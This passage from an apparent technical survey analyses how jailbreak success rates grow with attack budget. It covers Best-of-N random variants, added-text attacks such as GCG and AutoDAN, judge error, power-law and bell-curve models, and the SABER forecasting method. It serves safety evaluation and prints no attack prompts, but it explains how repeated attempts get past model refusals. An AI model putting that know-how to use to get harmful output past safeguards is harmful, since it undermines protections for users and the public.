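Systematic misses are worse, because if a judge never recognizes harmful answers in a certain style, requests that the model answers only in that style count as unbroken at any budget. The curve then levels off below the true success rate. This may have happened in Nguyen and colleagues' tests of DeepInception, an attack that uses fictional scenarios. The trained classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while the Qwen3 judge found 56. Without human labels for these responses, nobody can tell which judge was right. If the Qwen3 judge was right, a longer test with the classifier could have shown a flat line at zero while the attack kept succeeding.

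Biroli's audit suggests that judges can miss many harmful responses. Of 96 responses that neither judge had flagged, three were harmful. If the same share of all 3.8 million unflagged responses were harmful, the judges would have missed about 120,000, roughly four times as many as they correctly flagged together. An estimate based on three responses could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but it is still a reason to doubt that the 39 requests in the last row of the table withstood the attack.

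Requiring two judges to agree removes false alarms but causes more misses. In Biroli's data, this rule would keep only about 15% of the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged. Agreement also doesn't prove that a verdict is correct, since on some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety* the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

### Comparing models and attacks

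*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against treating its unsafe-response rates as precise, but argues that its judge is stable enough to grade systems against a fixed reference. If the same judge scores every system, part of the error should cancel out.

That works only to the extent that the judge makes similar errors on every system. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy varied with both the attack and the target. On responses to plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% for a Gemma model. Large budgets magnify such differences. If a judge wrongly flags 0.05% of one model's harmless responses and 0.2% of another's, two equally robust models would show false success rates of 39% and 86% after 1,000 attempts.

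Attacks also differ in how much they benefit from false alarms. Repeated sampling gives the judge many chances to be wrong. Some other attacks use the judge's score to guide their search, which can lead them toward responses the judge wrongly flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed. In one comparison, this correction moved repeated sampling from the most successful attack to the least.

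This correction fits a test that stops at the first flag. Such a test misses any real success that would have come later, so the paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request. If each flag has an independent 14% chance of being real, ten flags include at least one real success 78% of the time. At the 2% rate found on Biroli's hardest requests, the chance is only 18%. Extra flags are therefore most useful when a person reads the flagged responses.

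### Whether a winning prompt works again

Even a correct verdict shows only that a prompt worked once. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get help one time and a refusal the next. An attack that keeps the first prompt to succeed will therefore often keep one that succeeded by chance.

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 variants of a request each succeed once in 1,000 tries on average, and the other 10 succeed half the time. A variant picked at random succeeds 0.6% of the time. One that has just succeeded will succeed again about 42% of the time on average, because it is probably one of the 10. If all 1,000 variants had the same 0.6% chance, one that had just succeeded would still have only a 0.6% chance of succeeding again. Re-running successful variants therefore helps to show whether the search found a better prompt or just had more chances.

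*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, re-ran successful prompts 100 times each. On average, they produced harmful responses 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The paper concludes that the attack exploits randomness in the system instead of finding reliable patterns. But if a request took hundreds of attempts to break, a 30% repeat rate would be far higher than the success rate of a random attempt, which suggests that the search also found better prompts.

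Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe a jailbreak prompt that worked in only 5 of 10 repeats, although the attack had a nominal ASR of 80%. The two figures are compatible, since an attack can break 80% of requests with prompts that each work half the time. For someone who needs one harmful answer, a single success is enough, and ASR@N counts it properly. Someone who wants to reuse a prompt that works half the time needs two attempts per answer on average.

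Some of the instability comes from the judge. Monteuuis and colleagues counted a prompt as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts out of ten, which lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they turned off the randomness in the judge's output, so unstable verdicts had caused it.

### Checking the judge

A careful evaluator states the definition of success and the score threshold, and estimates $f$ on harmless responses that resemble the attack's failures, including garbled and evasive answers. Testing only on clean refusals would make the judge look more accurate than it is. The larger the budget, the smaller $f$ must be. To keep the false success rate below 5% at 1,000 attempts, $f$ must be below about 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000 harmless responses. Few automated judges are likely to meet that standard, so large-budget tests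 need people to read at least some of the flagged responses.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of manual checks among the common faults of safety evaluations. When time is short, reviewers should check the late successes first, since these are the most likely to be false alarms and they determine the upper end of the curve. A random sample of unflagged responses is also worth reading, because only those responses can reveal successes the judge missed.

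Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a final judge separate from the one that guides the attack. They also suggest sending the unaltered request as many times as the attack is allowed to try, which shows how much of the success comes from the extra attempts alone. Finally, the evaluator should sample new responses to each winning prompt and report the prompt's success rate alongside ASR@N. A confirmed success should stay on the curve even if it doesn't repeat.

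## How repeated sampling produces the curve

Repeated sampling, which tries random variants of a request until one works, is the easiest attack to analyze because it doesn't use failed attempts to choose the next one. If the judge makes no mistakes, each request's chance of success on a single attempt determines the whole curve.

### One request

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. By the same reasoning as for false alarms in the previous section, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

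$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

The attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about $0.7/p$ attempts, which is 69 if $p$ = 1%. The chance that every attempt has failed falls exponentially, because each further attempt multiplies it by $1-p$. Unless $p$ is zero, enough attempts will break the request.

The formula requires attempts that really differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with the randomness in its output turned off. The attempts differed only through side effects of how the server grouped its computations, so they were close to a single attempt repeated. The paper recommends checking how many of the $N$ responses to a typical request are distinct. In its main tests, 97% to 100% were.

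Sending new variants also helps more than asking for new responses to an old one. If one in 100 variants of a request always works and the others never do, 100 random variants give the attacker a 63% chance of success, while 100 responses to one random variant give only a 1% chance. Biroli proves that, for any request, several responses to one variant never do better than the same number of responses to separate variants. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, 500 random variants broke 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 repeats of the original wording on three commercial models. Some of that gain may have come from the variants having a higher average chance of success than the original wording, not from variety alone.

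### Averaging over many requests

A benchmark contains easy and hard requests. If request $i$ has per-attempt probability $p_i$, the failure rate over $n$ requests is the average of their separate chances of failure:

$$F(N)=1-\mathrm{ASR@}N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^N.$$

If one request has $p$ = 10% and another has $p$ = 0.1%, then after 100 attempts the first has a 0.003% chance of still being unbroken and the second has a 90% chance. Almost all the remaining failures therefore come from the second. $N$ attempts almost always break requests with $p$ well above $1/N$ and rarely break those with $p$ well below it, so the failure rate is roughly the share of requests with $p$ below $1/N$.

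As the budget grows, the curve depends on fewer and harder requests. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies success over repeated attempts, notes that knowing whether an item's chance of success is 25% or 75% reveals almost nothing about the curve at large budgets. The paper therefore recommends using most attempts on the hardest items.

Three imaginary models, each with an ASR@1 of 1%, show how much the spread of difficulty affects the curve. For the first model, every request has $p$ = 1%. For the second, $p$ follows a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.1 and 9.9. For the third, a tenth of requests have $p$ = 10% and the rest have $p$ = 0.

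| Attempts per request | All requests equal | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | A tenth at 10%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |

The three models look similar at 10 attempts and completely different at 1,000. With the Beta distribution, about half of all requests have $p$ below one in 10,000, and a third have $p$ below one in a million. Its failure rate is

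$$F(N)=\prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{9.9+j}{10+j}\approx 1.25\,N^{-0.1},$$

so halving the failure rate takes about 1,000 times as many attempts ($2^{10}$). The third model's curve levels off at 10% because this attack can never break the other 90% of requests.

If attempts are independent, no model with an ASR@1 of 1% can have a higher curve than the one in the first column. For a given ASR@1, unequal difficulty can only lower ASR@N, because making some requests easier raises it less than making others harder lowers it. An evaluator who puts the average success rate into the formula for a single request therefore gets an upper limit, which may be far above the true ASR@N.

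### The power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* drew attention to the shape of these curves in 2024. Its authors attacked eight text models, using 159 harmful requests and up to 10,000 random variants of each. People reviewed the responses that the automated judge had flagged. The attack broke 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although a single plain request had succeeded against Sonnet only 0.6% of the time. With 100 variants, the rate on Sonnet was 41%. The models are now old, but the paper's description of the curve started a debate that is still going on. For most models,

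$$-\ln(\mathrm{ASR@}N)\approx aN^{-b}.$$

This is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the left side by the same factor. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, it is a straight line with slope $-b$. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the fitted $b$ was 0.31, so ten times as many attempts roughly halved $-\ln(\mathrm{ASR})$. When ASR is close to 100%, $-\ln(\mathrm{ASR})$ nearly equals the failure rate, so the failure rate follows the same power law. The two differ at lower success rates, so at an ASR of 50%, $-\ln(\mathrm{ASR})$ is 0.69 while the failure rate is 0.5.

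The fit wasn't perfect. GPT-4o's curve bent slightly toward faster success than the power law implies. The curves of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B leveled off at large budgets, but the paper attributes this to its grading, because the attack on a request stopped once a response was flagged, even if a reviewer later rejected that response.

A power law is surprising here because the chance of failure on each request falls exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential decline on every individual request in the Best-of-N data. They showed that averaging over requests can still produce a power law if enough of them have $p$ close to zero.

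The derivation takes a few lines. Let $f(p)$ describe how requests are distributed over values of $p$, and suppose that near zero it behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$ for positive constants $C$ and $b$. A smaller $b$ means more very hard requests. At large $N$ only small values of $p$ matter, and for these $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-Np}$. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) completes the calculation by changing variables to $z=Np$:

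$$F(N)\approx\int_0^\infty e^{-Np}\,Cp^{b-1}\,dp=CN^{-b}\int_0^\infty e^{-z}z^{b-1}\,dz=C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a Beta distribution, the exponent $b$ equals the distribution's first parameter, so the failure rate in the table falls as $N^{-0.1}$. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models* bases its predictions on this distribution.

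Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a true power law at large budgets implies that kind of pile-up near zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that if very hard items are rare enough, the failure rate falls faster than any power of $N$. Schaeffer and colleagues had already found that the curve for Llama 3 8B fell faster than a power law. The attack had broken every request within its budget, so the data contained no group of extremely hard requests.

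Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence. Because the Best-of-N attack stopped at its first success, the data for a broken request consist mostly of the number of attempts it took. A request broken on attempt 5,000 might have $p$ near one in 5,000, or it might be several times easier to break and the attacker was unlucky. They expect this to have only a minor effect on their results. They also suggest that benchmarks may favor power laws because people choose test items with a range of difficulty, and that researchers may be more likely to report a power law than a less tidy pattern.

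### When an exponential factor appears

The argument so far assumes that some requests come arbitrarily close to $p$ = 0. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, asked what happens if even the hardest requests keep some minimum chance of success, $p_{\min}$. Let $\mu=-\ln(1-p_{\min})$, which is close to $p_{\min}$ when that is small. A single attempt then fails with probability at most $e^{-\mu}$. Their theorem assumes that the share of requests close to this maximum shrinks as a power of the distance from it:

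$$\Pr\left[1-p\ge e^{-\mu}(1-\varepsilon)\right]\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\nu}\quad\text{as }\varepsilon\to 0,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\nu$ is zero or more. A larger $\nu$ means that fewer requests lie near the maximum. If the assumption holds, then at large $N$

$$F(N)\approx c\,\Gamma(\nu+1)\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}.$$

If $p_{\min}$ is zero, so is $\mu$, and the formula reduces to Schaeffer and colleagues' power law, with $\nu=b$. If $p_{\min}$ is above zero, the exponential factor eventually dominates. With $p_{\min}$ = 0.1%, it lowers the failure rate by only a tenth at 100 attempts but divides it by about 2.7 at 1,000 and by more than 20,000 at 10,000. A failure-rate curve can therefore resemble a power law up to about $1/p_{\min}$ attempts and then fall much faster.

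Halder and colleagues compared plain requests with requests that included added text designed to weaken refusals. They call this prompt injection, although here the user is the attacker. The added text came from two existing attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. On several Llama and OLMo models, plain requests gave roughly a power law, and the added text could produce the faster, partly exponential decline. The change depended on the strength of the model as well as the attack. With the added text, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent strongly, while the curve for a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law.

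They explain the difference with a model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which the added text pulls the language model's output toward unsafe answers. If the pull is weak, some requests remain almost perfectly safe, so $p_{\min}$ stays at zero, while a strong pull gives every request at least some chance of an unsafe answer. The theorem follows from the assumption about the hardest requests alone, so it doesn't depend on the magnet model.

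### A drifting exponent and a finite set of requests

Biroli disputes both the fixed exponent and the usual reading of the exponential turn. The main tests ran the 400 harmful requests described in the previous section against Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each request, Biroli collected 300 responses to each of 100 random variants and used them to fit a model of the attack. To test larger budgets, Biroli then collected one response to each of 10,000 new variants per request. Biroli made the variants by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the model. A smaller check with random changes to the text itself gave the same general pattern.

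The theory borrows from the physics of particles crossing energy barriers. For variant $a$ of request $i$, the chance of a harmful response is

$$p_{i,a}=e^{-\alpha_i-\eta_{i,a}/T},$$

with a maximum of 1. The barrier $\alpha_i$ belongs to the request, $\eta_{i,a}$ is an extra barrier that changes at random from variant to variant, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across requests and variants.

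With one response per variant, only the average over variants matters. Each request then has an effective barrier $E_i=-\ln p_i$, so a barrier of 4.6 corresponds to $p$ = 1%. Biroli finds that these barriers roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu_E$ and standard deviation $\sigma_E$. This leads to

$$F(N)\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(-Ne^{-E}\right)\right],$$

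where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests. Ten times as many attempts overcome barriers about 2.3 units higher. In the upper tail of a bell curve, each such step removes a larger fraction of what remains, so the failure rate falls by a growing factor. The local exponent, which is the steepness at one point on log-log axes, therefore keeps rising roughly in proportion to $\ln N$. A power law would have the same local exponent throughout.

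The results for the 7-billion-parameter model support this. Between 30 and 3,000 attempts, the local exponent of the failure rate rose from 0.33 to 0.89 according to one judge, and from 0.13 to 0.65 according to a stricter one. Some rise would occur even if *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*'s formula were exactly right, because it describes $-\ln(\mathrm{ASR})$, not the failure rate. But under that formula, the exponent can't exceed $b$, and when Biroli fitted the formula to the first 100 attempts, its exponent stayed between 0.13 and 0.28. Biroli's own model also predicted the results at larger budgets more accurately than the formula did.

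The exponential turn has a simpler possible cause. Any real benchmark is finite, so one of its requests is the hardest. Once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the failure rate over $n$ requests is about

$$F(N)\approx\frac{(1-p_{\min})^N}{n},$$

where $p_{\min}$ now belongs to that one request. This is a pure exponential, and it begins at around $1/p_{\min}$ attempts even if the model has no minimum chance of failure across all possible requests. A larger benchmark would probably include a still harder request, and the turn would come later.

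Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset's curve followed the general pattern until the subset's hardest request began to determine its shape, which happened after more attempts in larger subsets. On the 3-billion-parameter model, with the Granite Guardian judge, the full set reached this point at about 110 attempts, and the local exponent then rose from about 2 to about 100. The judge's false alarms dominate this end of the curve. With the stricter HarmBench classifier, the full set did not reach that point within 10,000 attempts, and the fitted model puts it at about 20,000.

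### Weighing the two explanations

Biroli's argument is consistent with the theorem. For a finite set with one hardest request, Halder and colleagues' formula holds with $\nu=0$ and $c=1/n$, and gives the same exponential. The disagreement is over whether a turn in a measured curve shows that an attack gives every harmful request a minimum chance of success, or only that the benchmark has run out of hard requests.

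A finite benchmark could produce the contrast between plain requests and added text, even though that contrast seems to favor a real minimum. Suppose the added text raises the hardest request's chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The curve's turn then moves from around 100,000 attempts to around 1,000, where a test of a few thousand attempts can detect it. Similarly, the stronger model's curve may be straighter because its hardest requests need more attempts than the test allowed.

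Biroli's tests are also limited to random variations, and the theory excludes attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN, which improve a prompt step by step. An optimized piece of text might weaken refusals so broadly that every request has at least some minimum chance of success. Repeating the subset test with such text would help show whether this happens. The turn should move as the benchmark grows if the finite set causes it, and stay in place if there is a true minimum.

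Even that test would cover only the budgets the evaluator tried. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) gives two distributions of difficulty that produce exactly the same results when every request gets 64 attempts. One spreads $p$ evenly between 0 and 1, and its failure rate is $1/(N+1)$ at every budget. The other allows only a finite number of values of $p$, all above zero, and its failure rate eventually falls exponentially. Testing more requests 64 times each would make the measured part of the curve more precise, but distinguishing the two distributions would require extending the curve with more attempts per request.

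Current evidence supports the drifting exponent well for the smaller models that Biroli studied, and a single power law is best treated as an approximation over a limited range of budgets. It is still unknown whether any attack leaves a model with a minimum chance of failure on every harmful request. The table lists the long-run behavior under each assumption.

| Requests with very small $p$ | Failure rate at large $N$ |
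|---|---|
| None below some minimum above zero | Falls exponentially, sometimes with a power-law factor |
| Numerous, with density like $Cp^{b-1}$ | Falls as $N^{-b}$ |
| Rarer, with barriers on a bell curve | Falls with an exponent that keeps rising |
| A share $s$ with $p$ exactly zero | Levels off at $s$ |

### What steepness measures

In all these explanations, the curve's steepness depends on how unequal the requests are. Improving the model uniformly barely changes the steepness, so a steep curve is not good evidence that a model is weak. If training divided every $p$ by ten, an attacker would need about ten times as many attempts to reach any given success rate. The curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic budget axis and keep its shape. The Best-of-N results fit this, since many fitted lines had similar slopes but very different heights.

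*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) reaches a related result in a simplified mathematical model of learning. Once the system has learned the average answer well enough, the slope at large budgets depends only on the distribution of the hardest cases and not on the amount of training data.

Biroli's fitted values for two other models show how a greater spread of difficulty can make a model easier or harder to break, depending on the attack budget. The typical request was slightly easier to break on Llama 3.1 8B than on Gemma 2 9B, but the spread was much larger ($\sigma_E$ of 1.89 against 0.69). The fits imply that 10 attempts would break about 51% of requests on Llama and 41% on Gemma. Llama's curve is shallower, and after 1,000 attempts about 1.5% of requests would remain unbroken on Llama but only about 0.002% on Gemma. These figures come from the less reliable judge, with noise levels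 chosen separately for each model, so they are better for illustrating the effect than for ranking the models.

The spread also depends on the attack and the judge. Biroli tested one Qwen model on the same 100 requests, with the same judge, at different levels of random noise. At the lowest noise level, a request one standard deviation harder than average needed about 5 times as many attempts as an average one. At the highest level, it needed only 1.7 times as many. The steepness therefore changed with the noise level alone. Switching to the stricter judge on the full set of 400 requests doubled $\sigma_E$.

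The choice of requests also affects the curve's steepness. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* ranked requests by the number of attempts needed to break them and found similar rankings on most pairs of models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. This suggests that some requests are harder on almost all models, and the benchmark's compiler decides how many of them to include. The correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5 for a model with circuit breakers, a defense that interrupts harmful output from inside the model, so a defense can also change which requests are hard. An evaluator can attribute a difference in steepness to the defense only if the requests, the attack and the judge stay the same. Even then, the difference shows how evenly each defense protects against that attack across requests. The curve's horizontal position better indicates how many attempts the attacker needs.

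## Extrapolating to budgets nobody has tested

An evaluation may stop at 100 attempts per request, while an attacker with a simple script can make thousands, and the users of a popular model together make millions. Testing at that scale soon becomes too expensive, because even 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests produce about 1.6 million responses that a judge has to score. Evaluators therefore often measure the start of the curve and extrapolate the rest.

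Forecasting is difficult because the requests that matter most at large budgets look alike in a small test. Suppose three requests have success probabilities of 0.1%, 0.001% and zero per attempt. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts on each will probably see no successes. After 10,000 attempts on each, the attack will almost certainly have broken the first request, but it has only about a 10% chance of breaking the second and cannot break the third. Any forecast therefore depends on an assumption about how many of the unbroken requests are of each kind.

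The simplest assumption is that the curve continues as a power law. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* fitted its formula to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the attack success rate at 10,000. For text attacks, the forecasts missed by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were close for models with low final success rates but consistently too low for models with high ones.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* gives several reasons to distrust a line fitted to the curve. All the points on the curve come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, although ordinary regression assumes they are. A power law may also hold only at large budgets. If the failure rate is the sum of a large term that falls quickly and a small term that falls slowly, a short test mostly measures the large term, and a line through the results will overestimate how fast the attack breaks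 the remaining requests. The paper instead fits a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each request.

### SABER, step by step

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* turns the same idea into a forecasting method called SABER. The evaluator first makes $n$ attempts at each request and counts the successes, $k_i$.

The next step is to assume that per-attempt probabilities follow a Beta distribution across requests, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Under this assumption, the chance of $k$ successes in $n$ attempts at a randomly chosen request is

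$$\Pr(k)=\binom{n}{k}\frac{\mathrm{B}(k+\alpha,\;n-k+\beta)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $\mathrm{B}$ is the Beta function, which makes the distribution's total probability equal 1. A computer searches for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely. Using the counts matters most for requests with no successes. Dividing 0 by 100 would set their per-attempt probability to exactly zero, whereas the Beta distribution allows it to be small but positive.

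The last step is the forecast itself. With a Beta distribution, the failure rate at large budgets falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as the previous section showed. Going from $n$ to $N$ attempts therefore multiplies it by $(n/N)^{\alpha}$, and

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The forecast starts from the measured ASR@$n$ and needs only $\alpha$ from the fit. Suppose ASR@100 is 40% and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Ten times as many attempts multiply the failure rate by $10^{-0.3}$, or about 0.5, so the failure rate falls from 60% to about 30% and ASR@1,000 is about 70%.

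Solving the formula for $N$ gives the budget needed to reach a target success rate $\tau$:

$$N_\tau\approx n\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The table applies both formulas to the same measured ASR@100 of 40%.

| $\alpha$ | ASR@1,000 | ASR@1,000,000 | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | 90% | 25 million |
| 0.3 | 70% | 96% | 400,000 |
| 0.4 | 76% | 98% | 50,000 |

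The success rate at 1,000 attempts is not very sensitive to $\alpha$, but the budget needed for 95% differs by a factor of 500 between the first and last rows. A larger $\alpha$ means faster growth. (The paper's text describes a small $\alpha$ as a sign of fast growth at one point, which contradicts its own formula.)

The SABER paper also derives a confidence interval for the forecast from the uncertainty in $\alpha$. The interval doesn't account for errors in the measured ASR@$n$ or the possibility that a Beta distribution is the wrong shape.

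### Forecasts up to 1,000 attempts

To test SABER, its developers ran three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, using 159 requests from HarmBench and two judges. One attack randomly changed the request's characters. The other two used a specially trained model, one to write text to add to the request and the other to rewrite it entirely. The developers collected 10,000 responses per request, which gave them an accurate value for ASR@1,000, and then forecast that value from a random 100 of those responses.

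Across the 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, SABER's forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. The baseline treats the observed share of successes on each request as its exact per-attempt probability. It therefore predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never break, and that a request with at least one success is almost certain to break within 1,000. In effect, it predicts that the curve will stop rising at 100 attempts. Its average error is therefore roughly how much the curves rose after that point, which means SABER predicted most of the rise.

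Near the top of a curve, an error of a few percentage points can be a large relative error in the share of requests that remain unbroken. In six of the 12 combinations, the true ASR@1,000 was above 97%. For the rewriting attack on Llama, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, SABER predicted 96.4% and the true value was 98.7%. The forecast was only 2.3 points too low, but it implied that 3.6% of requests would remain unbroken, almost three times the actual 1.3%.

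SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations. The largest miss was a forecast of 82.5% where the true value was 88.6%. The paper does not identify the cause, but Biroli's finding that the curve's exponent keeps rising would explain the low forecasts. A method that estimates the exponent from the first 100 attempts and then holds it fixed will overestimate how many requests still have no successful attempt at larger budgets.

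The ranking of two attacks also reversed as the budget grew. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier, the added-text attack had the higher success rate at one attempt, but random character changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.16 for added text and 0.37 for character changes, so a tenfold increase in attempts cuts the failure rate by about 31% and 57% respectively. At 1,000 attempts, the added-text attack had succeeded on 75% of requests and the character changes on 93%.

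### Forecasts up to 10,000 attempts

Biroli ran a harder test, extrapolating a hundredfold from 100 random variants of each request to 10,000, on Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Biroli compared three methods: a new model in which the difficulty of requests roughly follows a bell curve, a Beta fit, and a plain power law. Errors were measured in the logarithm of the failure rate, so a forecast of 2% is equally wrong whether the true value is 1% or 4%. The table converts the average errors into factors, where a factor of 2 means that the forecast failure rate was typically twice or half the measured one.

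| Target and judge | Biroli's model | Beta fit | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, HarmBench classifier | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| 3 billion, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| 7 billion, HarmBench classifier | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 7 billion, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Biroli's model was clearly the most accurate. The Beta fit did no better than the power law on the larger target. With the less reliable judge, Granite Guardian, the power law was off by a factor of about 20 on the smaller target, but the end of that curve is mostly false alarms.

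The advantage held on new requests. Biroli fitted each model to a random half of the 400 requests and predicted the failure rate on the other half. Under the two stricter judging methods, the predictions from Biroli's model were off by factors of 1.05 to 1.16, and those from the Beta fit by 1.27 to 1.61.

The comparison is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about how little data a forecaster needs. Biroli's fit used 30,000 responses per request, three times the budget it forecast, so these results don't show that a small test can forecast as accurately.

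A forecast can also look accurate because the curve hardly moves. Biroli attacked one of the Qwen models with 200 HarmBench requests. Under the two stricter ways of judging success, 86 and 135 of the requests had still not succeeded after 1,950 attempts. In both cases, all the forecasting methods came within about 10% of the measured failure rate, so the test gave no reason to prefer any of them.

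### When one Beta distribution doesn't fit

A Beta distribution with positive parameters implies that every request will break eventually. Some requests may in fact be impossible to break with a given attack, for instance because a filter always blocks them. The SABER paper suggests handling this by assuming that a share $\pi$ of requests has a per-attempt probability of exactly zero:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx(1-\pi)\left(1-CN^{-\alpha}\right),$$

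where $C$ is a constant that depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This is a zero-inflated Beta distribution, and its curve levels off at $1-\pi$.

*Depth, Not Breadth* tried a fit of this kind on an attack that sent the same encoded request 100 times to a model with a self-checking defense. The results were poor on all three models.

| Target | Measured ASR@100 | ASR@100 from the fit | Forecast ASR@1,000 |
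|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The fit underestimated the data it came from, and its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were lower than the success rates already measured at 100. That is impossible because the success rate can't fall as attempts increase. The paper attributes the error to a mix of two groups of requests, one that broke on nearly every attempt and a long tail that rarely broke. A single Beta distribution couldn't represent both, even with the extra share of requests at zero. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about budgets above 100.

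The paper did not test SABER directly, because it used a simpler fitting method that matches summary statistics instead of maximizing the likelihood of the counts. But SABER's data showed a milder version of the problem. A Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. Some of the other three had too many requests that broke almost always or almost never for a Beta distribution to fit.

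SABER's formula would also have hidden the misfit, because it always passes through the measured ASR@$n$, whether or not the distribution is right. An evaluator with 100 attempts per request can test the distribution by fitting it to the first 20 attempts and comparing the forecast for 100 with the measured ASR@100.

### From one attacker to a whole user base

A developer may care less about the share of requests that break than about whether any attack will succeed across all the queries users send. If ASR@1 is 1% and each attempt targets a randomly chosen request, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%, even if 90% of the requests are immune to the attack.

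In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. To extrapolate to deployment scale, they estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. This estimate is useful even when every sampled response is harmless.

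Most of the risk often comes from the few worst queries, so the method looks only at the ten highest elicitation probabilities. It converts each probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fits a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-d},$$

where $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds, and the constants $c$ and $d$ come from the line. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 at least 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\ln Q$ by 0.75, and the forecast for the worst query in a million is about 5%.

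Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that sought harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some misses were much larger than ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low, and so falsely reassuring, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

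Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful answer, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer requires many samples. A model that gives the same help in other words would score as safe. To address this weakness, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of harmful output in general with less compute. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with sampled responses, counting a response as harmful if it contained a telltale keyword. In three quarters of cases, their method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

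Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a setting where the forecasts were consistently too low. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

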